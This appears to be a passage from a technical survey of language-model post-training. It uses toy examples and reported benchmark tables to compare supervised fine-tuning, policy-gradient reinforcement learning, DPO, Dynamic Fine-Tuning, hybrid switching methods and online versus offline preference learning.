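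Suppose the reward is the success label, the only demonstration is a, and $\mu$ is 0.1. The advantages are then 1 + 0.1/0.10 = 2 for a, 1 for b, and 0 for c and d. At this policy, the demonstration has the same effect as an extra point of reward for a. But once the policy's probability of a reaches 0.5, the bonus is only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so a demonstration is equivalent to a reward that shrinks as the policy learns to match it.

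The methods optimize different members of one family of objectives, and $\mu$ determines which. REINFORCE sets $\mu=0$ and SFT uses only the KL term, so Lv and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that all the methods share this objective.

### Three updates on the same policy

DPO fits the formula, although the paper's table of methods has no row for it. The denominator is the current policy, the preferred response has a positive advantage, and the rejected response has a negative advantage of the same size. At the reference policy with $\beta=1$, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5.

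As before, the policy for the 2.5-hours question has one adjustable score (logit) per response. The table shows how much each of the three signals changes each score at a learning rate of 1. For the success labels, the change is averaged over samples.

| Signal | a | b | c | d | Effect on pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success labels (REINFORCE) | +0.07 | +0.14 | −0.15 | −0.06 | +0.051 |
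| Demonstration of a (SFT) | +0.90 | −0.20 | −0.50 | −0.20 | +0.122 |
| a preferred to b (DPO) | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.035 |

The last column is a first-order estimate, so it is accurate only for small steps. The REINFORCE row gives the sensitivity of the pass rate to each score, so for DPO the estimate is 0.5 × 0.07 − 0.5 × 0.14 = −0.035. Only the signs of the three updates are directly comparable, because their sizes depend on the learning rate.

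Success labels raise b, the correct but clumsy answer, more than they raise any other response, while the demonstration and the preference both lower it. The demonstration still improves the pass rate because it lowers c even more.

The preference makes the pass rate worse even though the judge is right that a is better. The policy writes b more often than a, so lowering b loses more correct answers than raising a gains, and c and d take up the difference. For any pair of correct responses, the first-order effect of this DPO step is

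$$\tfrac12(1-p)\big(\pi(y^+)-\pi(y^-)\big)$$

where $p$ is the pass rate. This is negative whenever the policy writes the preferred response less often than the rejected one. In the earlier example with the brevity parameter, the damage came from responses sharing a parameter. Here each response has its own score, and the probability of a does rise.

The drop in the pass rate is small and temporary in this case. As DPO training continues, the pass rate falls from 30% to 28.8%, when a and b are equally likely. It returns to 30% when the probability of a has risen to 0.20 and that of b has fallen to 0.10, and it keeps rising from there. If the judge had preferred a to c, the same step would have raised the pass rate from the start, by 0.11 per unit.

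Whether the DPO step is a mistake depends on how much the developer values clarity. If a clumsy correct answer earns 1 point and wrong answers earn nothing, the step raises the expected reward when a clear correct answer earns more than about 1.64 points. A developer who cares only about correctness should expect pairs like this one to lower accuracy somewhat.

### One likelihood for demonstrations, pairs and rankings

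Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging VLMs and Embodied Intelligence with Deliberate Practice Policy Optimization*, unify the signals differently. They treat every signal as a preference and train the policy to make the observed preferences as likely as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{preference}\mid\pi)\big]$$

A preference can be a demonstration, a pair or a ranked list. For a demonstration, they take $P$ to be the probability that the policy produces it, so the objective is ordinary SFT. For a ranking, they use the Plackett-Luce model, in which a judge picks the best response from the whole list, then the best of those remaining, and so on:

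$$P(a\succ b\succ c\succ d)=\frac{e^{\hat r(a)}}{e^{\hat r(a)}+e^{\hat r(b)}+e^{\hat r(c)}+e^{\hat r(d)}}\times\frac{e^{\hat r(b)}}{e^{\hat r(b)}+e^{\hat r(c)}+e^{\hat r(d)}}\times\frac{e^{\hat r(c)}}{e^{\hat r(c)}+e^{\hat r(d)}}$$

The reward $\hat r$ is DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. With only two responses, the one remaining fraction is the Bradley-Terry probability that DPO uses.

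At the reference policy, every implicit reward is 0, so this ranking has probability 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/24. With $\beta=1$, the update changes the scores of a, b, c and d by +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08. The full ranking raises the pass rate by 0.19 per unit step, while the single pair does not raise it. The largest change is the decrease for d, the nonsense, although c is the policy's most common error.

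The model of choice changes between signals, so the construction is less unified than it looks. If we treat the demonstration of a as the expert's choice from all four responses, using the same implicit reward as the ranking, the scores change by +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, whereas SFT changes them by +0.90, −0.20, −0.50 and −0.20. A choice model gives SFT only if the reward is $\log\pi$, with no reference policy. Jeon and colleagues' framework uses one choice model throughout, but its reward is an unknown that the engineer infers, rather than a function of the policy.

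Success labels are harder to fit in because they don't rank one success above another. Zhang and colleagues state that the ranking likelihood recovers GRPO, but they don't derive it. If a group contains each of the four responses once, GRPO gives a and b an advantage of +1 and c and d an advantage of −1. We can imitate this by averaging the ranking update over the four orderings that put both successes above both failures. At the reference policy, a and b then rise by 0.58 each and c and d fall by 0.58 each, the same direction as GRPO. But as the policy learns to separate successes from failures, the ranking update shrinks towards zero while GRPO's advantages stay at +1 and −1, so the equivalence holds at best at the start of training.

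They trained a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model to answer questions about physical scenes and tasks, alternating between GRPO and SFT. After each round of GRPO, they collected the questions that the model always got wrong and used them, with related and general examples, for SFT. The model averaged 51.0 on five benchmarks, compared with about 40 after training on either signal alone with the same amount of data, and 33.5 before training. This is evidence for alternating between signals, but it doesn't test the shared likelihood either, because each phase used its usual loss.

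### When a demonstration is wrong

Lv and colleagues conclude from their objective that SFT and reinforcement learning can share one loss "without intrinsic conflict." This is true if every demonstration is also a success. A policy that always writes the demonstrated response then gets the highest possible reward and imitates the expert perfectly.

Suppose instead that the expert made the plausible mistake and demonstrated c, while the verifier correctly marks it as a failure. Let $x$ be the probability of c. The best policy never writes d, so up to a constant the objective is

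$$J=(1-x)+\mu\ln x$$

The derivative is $-1+\mu/x$, which is zero at $x=\mu$. With $\mu=0.1$, the optimal policy gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. There, the reward changes c's score by −0.09 and the demonstration changes it by +0.09, so the two cancel. More training or more samples won't help, because the policy is already optimal. With $\mu=0.5$, half of the answers are wrong, and with $\mu\geq 1$, all of them are.

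A more typical expert might write c in one demonstration out of ten and a in the rest. With $\mu=0.1$, the best policy then writes c about 0.9% of the time. That rate may be tolerable, but the signals still conflict, and the developer settles the conflict by choosing $\mu$. We can add any two objectives into one loss, but they conflict unless some policy is best for both.

The two signals can also conflict during training. Lv and colleagues argue that, given suitable data, every method in their framework should improve the common objective. At the example's starting policy, an SFT step on the wrong demonstration c lowers the pass rate by 0.098 per unit. It also lowers the common objective unless $\mu$ is above about 0.29.

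### What the shared form leaves open

Almost any training rule fits the four-part formula. If a loss depends on the policy only through its response probabilities, then by the chain rule the gradient is a sum of terms $w(y)\nabla\pi(y)$ with weights $w(y)$. Each term matches the formula if we set the mask to 1, the denominator to the current policy and the advantage to $w(y)\pi(y)$. Even a rule that rewards only the nonsense response d, with an advantage of 1 for d and 0 for everything else, fits as well as REINFORCE does.

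So two methods can both fit the formula and still learn different things, and either may fail. The formula does exclude some rules, such as a penalty on the size of the network's weights. It is mainly useful for comparing methods, because it shows which parts differ, so researchers can change one part at a time in experiments. The denominator in SFT is a good example, because researchers have made a testable claim about it.

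### SFT as a policy gradient

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite SFT as if the policy had to find the expert's response by sampling. If the demonstration is $y^*$, then

$$\nabla\log\pi(y^*)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ is 1 when the sample matches the demonstration and 0 otherwise. SFT is therefore a policy gradient with a reward for copying the expert exactly, divided by the response's probability. The example policy writes response a once in ten samples, so each match is weighted by ten.

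Wu and colleagues blame SFT's tendency to generalize worse than reinforcement learning on the inverse-probability weight, which they argue produces excessively large gradients when the expert's response is unlikely. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) call this "gradient explosion" in *GFT*.

The algebra doesn't support that description very well. The weight is $1/\pi(y)$, but $\nabla\pi(y)$ contains a factor of $\pi(y)$, and the two cancel. SFT changes the score of the expert's response by $1-\pi(y)$, which never exceeds 1. The change is 0.90 for a response with a probability of 0.10 and 0.9999 for one with a probability of 0.0001. The weight does make updates much larger for unlikely tokens than for likely ones, and many unlikely tokens may reflect only the expert's wording.

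### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues propose a correction called Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies the loss on each token by the policy's current probability for that token. The probability acts as a fixed weight, so no gradient flows through it. This cancels the inverse-probability weight and changes the update from $\nabla\log\pi$ to $\nabla\pi$, which is the same as setting the denominator in the four-part formula to 1.

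| Probability of the expert's token | Change in its score under SFT | Change in its score under DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

DFT learns most from tokens that the policy already gives about even odds, and very little from tokens that surprise it.

To test this, the researchers trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and measured average accuracy on five benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers per question.

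| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

SFT sometimes made a model worse on hard problems. It lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 6.7 to 2.5, while DFT raised it to 8.6. DFT also outperformed SFT when the training data came from the policy's own successes. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on about 140,000 of its own correct answers, averaged 35.4 with DFT and 24.0 with SFT. It averaged 32.0 with GRPO, which samples new answers during training instead of using that fixed set.

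These results support the token-level method more than the derivation that led to it. The derivation applies to whole responses, but weighting whole responses by their probability left Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at 15.8, slightly below its starting score. Only the token-level version gave the large gain. The whole-response weights were too small to be useful, since a 500-token response has a probability of 2^−500 if each token has a probability of 1/2.

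Some of that gain may come from the policy concentrating its probability on fewer tokens rather than getting better at mathematics. DFT pushed some tokens towards very high probabilities and others towards very low ones, and the lowest group was mostly punctuation and common words such as "the" and "let". The tests sampled answers at a temperature of 1, which leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged, so a more concentrated policy will make fewer random errors.

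DFT has a weakness when the policy is confidently wrong. In the 2.5-hours example, treating each response as a single action, a correct demonstration of response a raises its score by 0.09 under DFT, while a mistaken demonstration of response c raises its score by 0.25. The mistaken demonstration has more effect because the policy already favours c. The same weakness seems to appear with facts. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. The drop on medical questions in the tests of Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning fits this pattern. Wu and colleagues recommend ordinary SFT for teaching new facts.

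MaxRL improves on REINFORCE by adding an inverse-probability weight, while DFT removes such a weight from SFT. The two methods are compatible because the weights apply to different events. MaxRL divides by the probability of passing a verifier, which is low when a task is hard. SFT in effect divides by the probability of writing the expert's exact token, which can also be low because there are many good ways to phrase a solution, so extra weight makes more sense in MaxRL's case.

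### Later versions of the correction

Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning keeps DFT's weights and adds a KL penalty. Group Fine-Tuning (GFT), by Gan and colleagues, instead applies DFT's weight only to tokens whose probability is below a threshold and keeps the ordinary SFT update for all others. If the threshold were 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.20 would get a push of 0.80, while one with a probability of 0.19 would get only 0.15.

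GFT also compares a group of responses to each question, made up of one expert solution, three solutions from a larger model and four from the policy itself. As in GRPO, each response's advantage depends on its reward relative to the group, so training can also make correct answers other than the expert's more likely.

Gan and colleagues retested the earlier methods and found a much smaller lead for DFT over SFT than Wu and colleagues had. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, Wu and colleagues reported 18.8 for SFT and 38.1 for DFT with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while Gan and colleagues reported 31.3 and 36.4. The table shows averages over the six benchmarks Gan and colleagues used.

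| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 46.8 | 53.6 |
| DFT | 49.7 | 56.8 |
| Anchored SFT | 43.6 | 58.5 |
| GRPO | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| GFT without the larger model's solutions | 52.5 | 59.3 |
| GFT | 54.9 | 61.8 |

SFT, DFT and Anchored SFT used 100,000 questions with one solution each, while GRPO and GFT used 10,000 questions with eight solutions each. For the 7B model, the larger model's solutions account for about 2.5 points of GFT's three-point lead over GRPO, although Gan and colleagues say these solutions make only a marginal difference. The correction to SFT's weights probably helps with mathematics, but less than the original results suggested.

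### Switching signals by pass rate

Lv and colleagues use their framework to motivate Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), which chooses between SFT and reinforcement learning separately for each question. It works as follows:

1. Sample eight responses from the policy and check them with a verifier.
2. If the share of correct responses is above a threshold, update the policy with GRPO on those eight responses.
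3. Otherwise, discard them and update the policy with SFT on an expert's solution.

For the Qwen models the threshold is 0, so the policy trains on the expert's solution only if all eight attempts fail. That happens 92% of the time at a pass rate of 1%, but only 6% at a pass rate of 30%. The share of SFT updates therefore falls as the policy improves, without a preset schedule.

The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. LUFFY is an earlier method that mixes demonstrations into reinforcement learning in a fixed proportion.

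| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 15.6 | 4.6 |
| SFT | 44.5 | 36.9 | 5.9 |
| GRPO | 43.1 | 34.0 | 9.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 46.5 | – | – |
| LUFFY | 49.8 | 34.7 | 13.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 41.9 | 18.2 |

HPT wasn't best on every benchmark. On the 2025 AIME, the 7B model scored 21.9 with HPT and 22.8 with SFT alone. On MATH-500, the 7B model trained with HPT solved 58 problems that the GRPO model missed, and missed 15 that the GRPO model solved. The HPT model also had the highest chance of at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts. The LLaMA results for the other methods come from the LUFFY paper, so differences in setup may explain part of the gap between those methods and HPT.

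Using more demonstrations made the results worse. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1/8 lowered the 1.5B model's average from 41.9 to 38.7, and a threshold of 2/8 gave 39.0. When the policy can already solve a problem 30% of the time, a threshold of 2/8 still trains it on the expert's solution 55% of the time.

When the team also replaced the SFT step with LUFFY's update, which sets the denominator to 1 and adds its own token weights, the average fell to 38.1. DFT removes the same inverse-probability weight and does better than SFT on mathematics, but HPT uses demonstrations only for questions the policy has just failed eight times. The expert's tokens are probably less familiar on those questions, and without the inverse-probability weight the policy learns little from unfamiliar tokens.

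HPT's success doesn't confirm the common objective. That objective holds $\mu$ constant, but HPT in effect changes it from question to question, using a switching rule based on experience rather than on the derivation. The most direct test would have been to add the SFT and reinforcement learning losses with a constant weight, which none of the main comparisons does.

Switching reduces the damage from a wrong demonstration if the policy can already solve the problem. If the expert demonstrates c in the 2.5-hours example, HPT trains on it in only 6% of groups at first, and almost never once the pass rate is high. With a constant $\mu$ of 0.1, the best policy would keep writing c 10% of the time. But on a question that the policy never solves, HPT trains on the mistake every time.

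*S-GRPO* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) switches under the same condition but keeps all but one of the failed attempts. If every attempt in a group fails, the expert's answer replaces the least likely one and gets a reward of 1. In a group of eight, the expert's answer then has an advantage of 2.65 and each remaining failure has an advantage of −0.38. The paper also presents SFT as GRPO with a single response. GRPO's formula gives a lone response an advantage of 0, so the paper has to set the advantage equal to the reward instead.

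Keeping the failures changes the update to b's score. Suppose the remaining attempts are five copies of c and two of d, and the expert's answer is a. Ignoring any KL penalty, the scores of a, b, c and d change by +0.33, 0, −0.24 and −0.09. HPT would use SFT here, which lowers b's score by 0.20 even though b is correct.

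## Why matching objectives still produce different policies

Preference pairs are a good test of whether a shared objective is enough to produce the same policy, because developers can train on the same pairs in two ways. They can adjust the policy directly with DPO, or fit a reward model and then run reinforcement learning. In theory both methods can produce the same policy, but in practice using a reward model and reinforcement learning usually produces a better one. When two training runs produce different policies, the cause may be the signal, the source of the responses or the loss. Most comparisons change at least two of these at once, so separating their effects takes care.

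### When the two routes must agree

Swamy and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward model. A global reward model gives a complete response one score. A local reward model's score is the sum of a policy's log-probabilities for the tokens in the response, so every policy defines a local reward model. If we ignore the reference policy, DPO amounts to fitting a local reward model.

Suppose that global and local reward models can express exactly the same scores, and that training always finds the best fit. Without a reference policy, the proof that both routes agree has three steps:

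1. Both routes minimize the same Bradley-Terry loss over the same set of scoring functions, so they find the same scores. On the direct route, the score of response $y$ is $\log\hat\pi(y)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy.
2. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus of strength 1 gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$.
3. Since $e^{\log\hat\pi(y)}=\hat\pi(y)$, and these probabilities already add up to 1, reinforcement learning returns $\hat\pi$.

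Another theorem, which includes the reference policy, shows that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty produces the same policy as DPO, provided that the network can represent the best policy. In the 2.5-hours example, if judges compare all four responses and choose according to rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0, both methods produce the policy from the derivation of DPO.

The results can differ if the reward model and the policy can't express the same things. Suppose, as in the earlier example, a network can adjust only its weight on brevity, and the wrong answer c is the briefest. The judges compare every pair equally often, and $\beta$ is 1. The table shows each route's pass rate with unlimited comparisons.

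| Limited to brevity | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither network | 65% | 65% |
| Both networks | 32% | 32% |
| Only the policy | 35% | 32% |
| Only the reward model | 32% | 65% |

An accurate reward model helps a limited policy slightly, because reinforcement learning accounts for how often the policy writes each response, while DPO counts every compared pair equally. The harm from a limited reward model is larger than this benefit, because a policy that could have done much better learns the reward model's errors.

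Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analyse mismatches of this kind in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They show that with exact optimization, either route can perform better, depending on the relative capacities of the reward model and the policy. A limited number of comparisons can create a further performance gap.

### Sampling adds no human information

During reinforcement learning the policy writes new responses, but the reward model scores them using only what it learned from the original comparisons. A result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, implies that these scores can't contain more information about the judges than the comparisons did:

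$$I(\text{judges' preferences};\text{new scores})\le I(\text{judges' preferences};\text{comparisons})$$

Here $I$ is the information that one quantity carries about another. Going through a reward model can lose some of this information but can't add any.

This argument doesn't apply when a program checks the answers, because each label it gives to a new on-policy sample adds information. The puzzle is why on-policy sampling should help when the set of human comparisons is fixed.

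The usual argument for training a policy on the states it reaches itself doesn't obviously apply to language models. DAgger teaches a car to get back onto the road after a mistake, but a language model normally can't delete a token it has already written.

### A controlled comparison

Swamy and colleagues tested the theory by training Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarize Reddit posts. They fine-tuned each model on about 117,000 demonstrations and then used about 93,000 preference pairs in two ways. For offline DPO, they trained on the pairs directly. For online DPO, they first trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and adding only one linear layer. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. Both methods used the same loss, optimizer and settings.

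GPT-4o compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. The table shows the win rates from a later version of Swamy and colleagues' paper, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT policy | 56.1% | 60.8% |
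| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO from the SFT policy took as many gradient steps as one pass of offline DPO, but its win rate was about six points higher. With 600 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the difference between the two online results for the larger model could easily be due to chance. Online training also scored better on the training objective, which suggests that the advantage didn't come only from GPT-4o's preferences.

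The online version was only mildly online, because the researchers sampled once from the starting policy instead of sampling again after each update. The human comparisons and the loss stayed the same, but the policy generated the responses in the training pairs. Each pair consisted of the best and worst of 25 responses, which probably differed more clearly than the responses in a typical human comparison.

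### Five explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues consider six explanations for the gap and find problems with five of them.

One explanation, proposed by Tang and colleagues in 2024, is that on-policy responses are valuable in themselves. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), they found that policies trained offline were better at classifying pairs, while those trained online were better at writing responses. This difference persisted across losses and in larger models. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how the samples help. The labels on those samples come from the old comparisons, and given a reward model, one could in principle calculate the best policy without sampling at all. The objection is weaker in practice because nobody can do this calculation for a real language model.

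DPO may also fail to keep the policy close to the reference policy, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't fully close it, and SimPO, an offline method with no reference policy, performs well on several benchmarks. Both versions in the summarization experiment also used the same form of regularization.

Online training might instead be an easier optimization problem. Both versions used the same optimizer, but extra examples can make a solution easier to find even when they add no information, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier. Swamy and colleagues tested this by adding prompts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the online training data but barely changed the win rate.

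Reward models may also make better use of varied data than policies do. To test this, the researchers replaced the human comparisons with pairs sampled only from the SFT policy and had GPT-4o choose the winners. A round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy despite the narrower data.

The same test weakens their case against on-policy responses as an explanation, though. When online DPO started from the SFT policy, it only matched offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since both versions were then training on samples from that policy. But the result suggests that the source of the responses accounts for at least part of the original six-point gap.

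The remaining possibility of the five is that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that earlier studies disagreed about whether online training is important. They argue that online training helps when the highest-reward responses lie outside the preference data, an argument that Swamy and colleagues cite.

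In Swamy and colleagues' tests, global reward models were better than local ones at picking the best of many sampled summaries, and DPO's implicit rewards were worst. The ranking was the same on held-out human comparisons, which resembled the training data, so better generalization to unfamiliar responses can't explain the global models' advantage there.

### Simple reward models narrow the search

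One proposed explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. Suppose a robot has to reach an unknown goal on an open 10-by-10 grid. A reward model only has to identify which of the 100 squares is the goal, which takes about 6.6 bits, and planning can then work out the directions. A policy that learns one of four directions for each square has $4^{100}$ possibilities, or 200 bits. If each comparison gives at most one bit, finding the goal takes at least 7 comparisons, while learning every direction separately takes at least 200.

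This seems to conflict with the equivalence theorem, which assumes that both networks can express the same functions. Swamy and colleagues reply that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they can express complicated ones. Training a reward model therefore tends to find a simple reward function, and reinforcement learning then finds a good policy for it. The two stages search only among policies that are best for some simple reward function. Under conditions similar to those of the first theorem, Swamy and colleagues prove that the result is the maximum-likelihood policy within this smaller set.

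DPO can't take the same shortcut, because a policy needs a score for every possible next token. If $r(y)$ is the reward for a complete response, the score for writing token $a$ after text $s$ is

$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\text{ beginning with }s,a}e^{r(y)}$$

Each token's score depends on a sum over every way of finishing the response, so the scores can be very complicated even when the reward is simple. Reinforcement learning derives these scores from the reward, while DPO has to learn them from the preference comparisons.

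Some evidence supports this account. Swamy and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, and a reward model much smaller than the policy did about as well as one as large as the policy. They also predicted that the online advantage would disappear if judging became about as hard as writing, and tested this in two ways.

In one test, the models wrote two-word summaries. Few choices come after the first token, so the policy has little planning to learn. Online DPO improved the offline policy by at most about one percentage point. In the other test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a reference summary appear in the right order. A perfect judge would have to store every reference summary, and could then write an ideal summary by copying the stored one. Online DPO gave no improvement here, but another pass of offline DPO helped slightly, so the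 policy still had room to improve.

The tests don't fully isolate this explanation. Far fewer two-word summaries are possible than longer ones, so a fixed set of pairs covers a larger share of them. The ROUGE-L pairs also came from the SFT policy, so the offline data were already close to on-policy. That probably doesn't fully explain the ROUGE-L result, because the pairs in the GPT-4o test came from the same policy and a round of online training still helped there.

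A large online advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as writing would count strongly against the explanation. So would an advantage that persisted with unlimited comparisons, because enough comparisons would determine the policy directly. When Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of their data, the advantage stayed roughly constant, which they take to mean that even the full dataset was far too small. They also predict a larger advantage on tasks that require long planning, but haven't tested this.

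### What the comparisons cover

A competing explanation is that the resulting policy depends on which responses the comparisons include. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage to reach the best policy, while partial coverage is enough for online reinforcement learning. Roughly, global coverage means that the data include the kinds of response any policy might produce, while partial coverage requires only those that policies near the reference policy might produce.

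For example, if judges compare only a and b, a policy can reach the lowest possible DPO loss and still write d, the nonsense response, 99% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference policy would be about 1.55, but the DPO loss doesn't measure that divergence directly.

Reinforcement learning does apply the KL penalty to the policy's own responses. If the reward model gives response a a reward of 1 and the others 0, the best policy writes nonsense 17% of the time, down from 20% at the start. But if the reward model mistakenly gives nonsense a reward of 5, the best policy writes it 97% of the time. So the comparisons still need to cover the responses that the reference policy is likely to write.

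The later version of the equivalence theorem allows for such cases by comparing sets of optimal policies. With only the pair a and b, both routes have some optimal policies that are sensible and others that almost always write nonsense. The theorem shows that the two sets are the same, but not which member each training run will reach. Coverage determines how large the sets are, and a network's bias toward simple functions may influence which member training reaches, so the two explanations are compatible.

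Song and colleagues also propose HyPO, which trains on offline pairs with a DPO-style loss but applies the KL penalty using new samples from the policy. HyPO did better than DPO even though these samples need no labels, so part of the benefit of online training comes from applying the KL penalty to the policy's current outputs.

### How fresh the responses need to be

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared DPO and GRPO on mathematics problems with checkable answers and on open-ended instructions. The two methods performed similarly when the responses came from the current policy or a periodically updated one, and all these versions did much better than offline training. In these tests, the source of the responses mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. On the mathematics problems, however, new responses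 also brought new verifier labels, so part of the advantage there may come from the extra information.

Offline responses can sometimes work as well as online ones. *Humanline* (2025) changes how the loss clips updates. With this change, offline versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO matched their online versions at following instructions. Offline GRPO did 1.6 times as well as it did without the change, and it trained over six times faster than online GRPO.

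This didn't work with every offline dataset. When the reference policy gave the responses very low probabilities, the resulting policy was worse. So whether the current policy could plausibly have written a response may matter more than whether it did. The amount of change to the loss also depends on the data, so it is hard to tell how much the data's source and the loss each contribute.

### The claim that SFT memorizes

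The same question arises when developers compare SFT with reinforcement learning on success labels. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama vision-language model on a card game and a navigation task. The card game required the model to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt explained the change. The navigation task used compass directions in training and directions such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test.

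The table shows scores under the changed rules. The card game scores are success rates, and the navigation scores are the accuracy of individual steps.

| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

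Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved every score while SFT lowered them all. The model trained with reinforcement learning also performed better when appearance changed, for example from black suits in training to red ones in testing.

These experiments changed the signal, the source of the responses, the feedback and the loss together, so they don't show that success labels are better than demonstrations in general. The reinforcement learning runs used the model's own attempts, and after each attempt the verifier returned a message that the model could use to revise its answer. The SFT runs imitated fixed answers. Reinforcement learning also started from a model that had already gone through some SFT, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilize the format of its answers.

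### Fixed prompts and missing reasoning

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the card game experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. SFT again failed when the instructions changed. In most runs, accuracy under the new instructions rose briefly and then fell almost to zero.

They suspected that the models had learned to ignore the instructions because these never changed during training. To check, they built fake environments. In one, the prompt told the model to write 1 for "up", but the scoring program accepted only "up". The Sokoban models scored almost as well there as on the original task, so they were still using the old words instead of following the new instructions.

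Lin and colleagues addressed this by varying the prompts while keeping the ordinary SFT loss. For each Sokoban example, they replaced the four action names with random words and explained those words in the prompt. In the card game, they trained with several different values for the face cards. Performance on unseen instructions improved greatly, and success in the fake environments fell sharply, as it should if a model follows its instructions.

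Chu and colleagues used only one rule in their reinforcement learning runs too, so fixed prompts can't be the whole explanation. A plausible reason for the difference is that the model's own attempts already depended on the instructions, and success labels reinforce what the model does. When trained on a fixed set of answers, the model can learn to reproduce them without using an instruction that never changes.

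Varied prompts weren't enough for harder puzzles, such as those with larger grids or five cards instead of four. Models trained only on final answers did much worse on these, and demonstrations with written reasoning helped considerably. With both varied prompts and reasoning, SFT matched or beat the reinforcement learning baselines. But the reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning. The results therefore show that SFT can pass on what that model learned, but they don't show that developers could have skipped the reinforcement learning.

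### Matching the amount of data

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, ask whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually gets a fair share of the data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics and twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 42.7 to 50.9 on mathematics and from 33.8 to 43.8 on the other tasks.

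In the first comparison, SFT used one correct solution per problem, either from the larger Qwen3-14B or from the model trained with reinforcement learning (the RL model). Both sources gave good mathematics scores. On the other tasks, both SFT models did worse than the RL model, but the one trained on the RL model's solutions did better than the one trained on Qwen3-14B's. A mixture with 70% of the solutions from the RL model did better than either source alone. The loss was the same throughout, so this comparison shows the effect of the source fairly clearly.

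Reinforcement learning generates eight attempts per problem, so training on one solution per problem uses less data. Hou and colleagues then matched the two methods in several ways.

| Quantity matched to reinforcement learning | Examples for SFT | SFT result on the other reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | about 15,000 | Clearly worse than reinforcement learning |
| Problems solved at least once | about 10,000 | Better than matching all problems |
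| Correct attempts | about 39,000 | Slightly worse than reinforcement learning |
| All attempts | about 138,000 | As good or better |

The largest dataset included about 98,000 attempts with wrong answers, so around 70% of the examples SFT imitated were failures. Hou and colleagues suggest that these attempts still contained useful steps. When they also mixed sources, taking 90% of the data from the model trained with reinforcement learning, SFT did better than reinforcement learning on the other tasks. This is good evidence that the SFT loss itself doesn't prevent generalization. But as in Lin and colleagues' experiments, the best data came from a model that had already learned from success labels.

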